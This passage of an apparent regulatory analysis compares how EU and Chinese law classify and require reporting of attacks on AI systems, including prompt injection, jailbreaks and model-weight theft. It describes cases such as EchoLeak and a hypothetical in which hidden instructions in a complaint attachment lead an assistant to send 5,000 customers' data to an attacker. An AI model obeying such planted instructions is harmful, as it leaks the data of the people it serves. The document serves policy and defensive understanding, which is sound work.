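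A customer's complaint or a media report starts the manufacturer's reporting period just as its own discovery would, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The law firm adds that the duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. But an injection worded like ordinary office correspondence may leave little sign of an attack, and the only record may be in the customer's logs. Some exploited flaws will go unreported because nobody recognises the attack.

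The Cline case shows the difference between the two kinds of report. The injection flaw was in the company's system for sorting bug reports, which its customers never installed, so it was probably not a vulnerability in the product. The unauthorised release did reach customers and could have counted as a severe incident. But it happened seven months before the reporting duty began, and ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that manufacturers need not report exploitation they already knew about by then.

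As of mid-October 2026, ENISA's platform accepted only compulsory reports. It will later accept voluntary reports of vulnerabilities and near misses, which would include a flaw like EchoLeak.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that is also a digital product will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's general requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. Article 15's list of attacks would still help to define that level.

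### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's broadest official list of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, written under the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. The committee published the first edition in September 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. The framework is legally non-binding guidance.

The first edition divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Its headings covered most attacks on AI systems. Version 2.0 builds on this division and adds a group for wider effects on society.

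| Event | Heading in the 2024 edition | Part of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or alters a model's parameters | Stealing and tampering | Inherent: models and algorithms |
| Someone misleads a model with specially written input | Adversarial attack | Inherent: models and algorithms |
| A system reveals personal or other data | Data leakage | Inherent: data |
| Someone exploits a flaw in the software around a model | Defects and backdoors | Inherent: systems |
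| A criminal uses AI to break into computers | Abuse for cyberattacks | Use |

The Chinese framework puts theft and tampering under one heading, although theft violates confidentiality and tampering violates integrity. It groups attacks by the part of the system they affect, whereas NIST groups them by the attacker's goal. A security team protecting model weights may find the Chinese grouping more convenient, because many of the same access controls prevent both theft and tampering.

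The framework's heading on theft covers a model's parameters, structure and functions, and mentions intellectual property and business secrets among the possible losses. The word "functions" makes it broader than NIST's definition of extraction, which requires the attacker to learn about the architecture or parameters. Distillation copies what a model can do, so it could count as theft under this heading. The framework would then apply to conduct that American companies attribute to Chinese developers, though the heading may be meant to cover only break-ins and reverse engineering.

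Jailbreaks fit best under adversarial attack, since a jailbreaker writes input to manipulate the model. The resulting harm, such as help with a weapon, belongs under the risks of use. Prompt injection also starts as an adversarial attack, but an injection like EchoLeak results in data leakage, a category that includes leaks through deceptive interactions with the system. The same attack can belong in two categories, as it can in the American defence law's list.

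The framework separates AI as a target from AI as a tool by classifying attacks on models as inherent risks and hacking with AI as a risk of use. The three White House documents of 2026 separate the two less clearly.

### Chinese law and technical standards

China's Cybersecurity Law is binding, and an amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 is the first in the law to deal with AI. It commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It also encourages the use of AI to improve cybersecurity, but it lists no attacks and gives companies no specific duty to prevent prompt injection or theft of model weights.

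The law does more through its older, general duties, which require companies that run networks to protect them against intrusion and data theft, prepare for emergencies and report security incidents. The amendments also raised the fines. A company whose failures lead to a large data leak can be fined up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000), or up to 10 million yuan for the most serious consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. These fines depend on the damage, so they apply whether the attacker used a stolen password or a planted document.

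Several other binding rules supply the details:

- The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires organisations to act on leaks of personal data and notify the authorities.
- Rules on software vulnerabilities, also from 2021, require suppliers of network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days.
- Incident reporting rules that took effect in November 2025 sort incidents into four grades and set deadlines in hours.
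- The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, govern services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover an assistant that a company uses only internally.

Stolen weights can also lead to a civil case. In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled that a rival of the video company Douyin had competed unfairly by copying the structure and parameters of Douyin's model for turning people's pictures into cartoons. A civil case gives the model's owner a remedy after a theft, but no regulator learns of the theft unless the owner reports it.

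The technical standards for generative services are less binding. TC260 issued basic security requirements in 2024, and a national standard based on them, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended. Companies still have good reason to follow it, because many public services need to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and officials can use the standard to judge these services.

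These requirements mostly concern what a model writes. Under the 2024 version, a model had to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything. But a fixed set of questions measures ordinary refusals, not resistance to adaptive attackers like those in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

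The 2024 requirements also asked providers to monitor input for malicious content, including "injection attacks". That term could cover both SQL injection and prompt injection, which need very different defences. A provider could filter database commands and consider the requirement met, while still running an assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The announcement itself creates no duties for companies. Any effect on prompt injection will depend on whether the standards require limits on what an agent can do and whether a law or regulation makes them compulsory.

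### One leak under both systems

Suppose a retailer uses an AI assistant to handle complaints. A supplier sells the assistant as an app that staff install, and runs the model on its own servers. An attacker files a complaint and attaches a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant reads the document, looks up 5,000 customers' names, addresses and orders, and sends them to the attacker. The retailer notices, and the supplier confirms what happened.

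| Place | Who reports | To whom | Heading | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Retailer | National data protection authority | Personal data breach | 72 hours |
| EU | Supplier | National CSIRT and ENISA | Actively exploited vulnerability | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a notification |
| EU | Developer of the model, if it is one of the largest | AI Office | Serious incident, on a broad reading | 15 days under the code |
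| China | Retailer | Authorities responsible for personal information | Leak of personal information | Immediate, with no set number of hours |
| China | Supplier | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Product vulnerability | Two days |

In the EU, the retailer's duty to report comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law. The retailer decides why and how to use the customers' data, so it must notify the authority even though the flaw was in the supplier's software. It must also tell the customers if the leak puts them at high risk, for example of fraud. The supplier must tell the retailer without undue delay and file its own report under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the assistant ran only in a browser, the supplier might have no duty under that Act, leaving the GDPR report as the only one.

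The AI Act adds little, because a complaints assistant is not normally high-risk and the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. It is unclear whether the model's developer must report the leak. The code of practice counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Read literally, that could require a report about many ordinary leaks in which a large model played a part. The developer could argue that the retailer and the supplier built the system that leaked, and that leaking 5,000 addresses is not the kind of harm the code is for. The developer may also never hear about the leak.

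In China, the retailer has to contain the leak at once and notify the authorities. It does not have to notify customers if its measures effectively prevent harm, unless the authorities order it to. Effective prevention would be hard to claim once an attacker has the data. With 5,000 victims, the leak would probably not reach the "relatively major" grade under the incident reporting rules, which starts at a million people's personal information. For leaks of that size or larger, an ordinary company has four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, while critical infrastructure operators have one hour. The generative AI measures would not apply, because only the retailer's staff use the assistant.

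None of these reports has to be classified as prompt injection. The EU data protection authority and its Chinese counterpart would record a leak, while the bodies that handle vulnerabilities would record a software flaw. Anyone counting prompt injections would have to read the descriptions in the reports, and a retailer that never found the hidden text could not describe the injection.

The two systems differ most when a researcher finds a flaw before any attacker does. The EU does not require the supplier to report a flaw that nobody has exploited. China requires the supplier to report it within two days of learning about it, if the authorities count susceptibility to prompt injection as a product vulnerability. Chinese officials would then get earlier warning, but they would also hold descriptions of unfixed flaws, which are useful to hackers as well as defenders.
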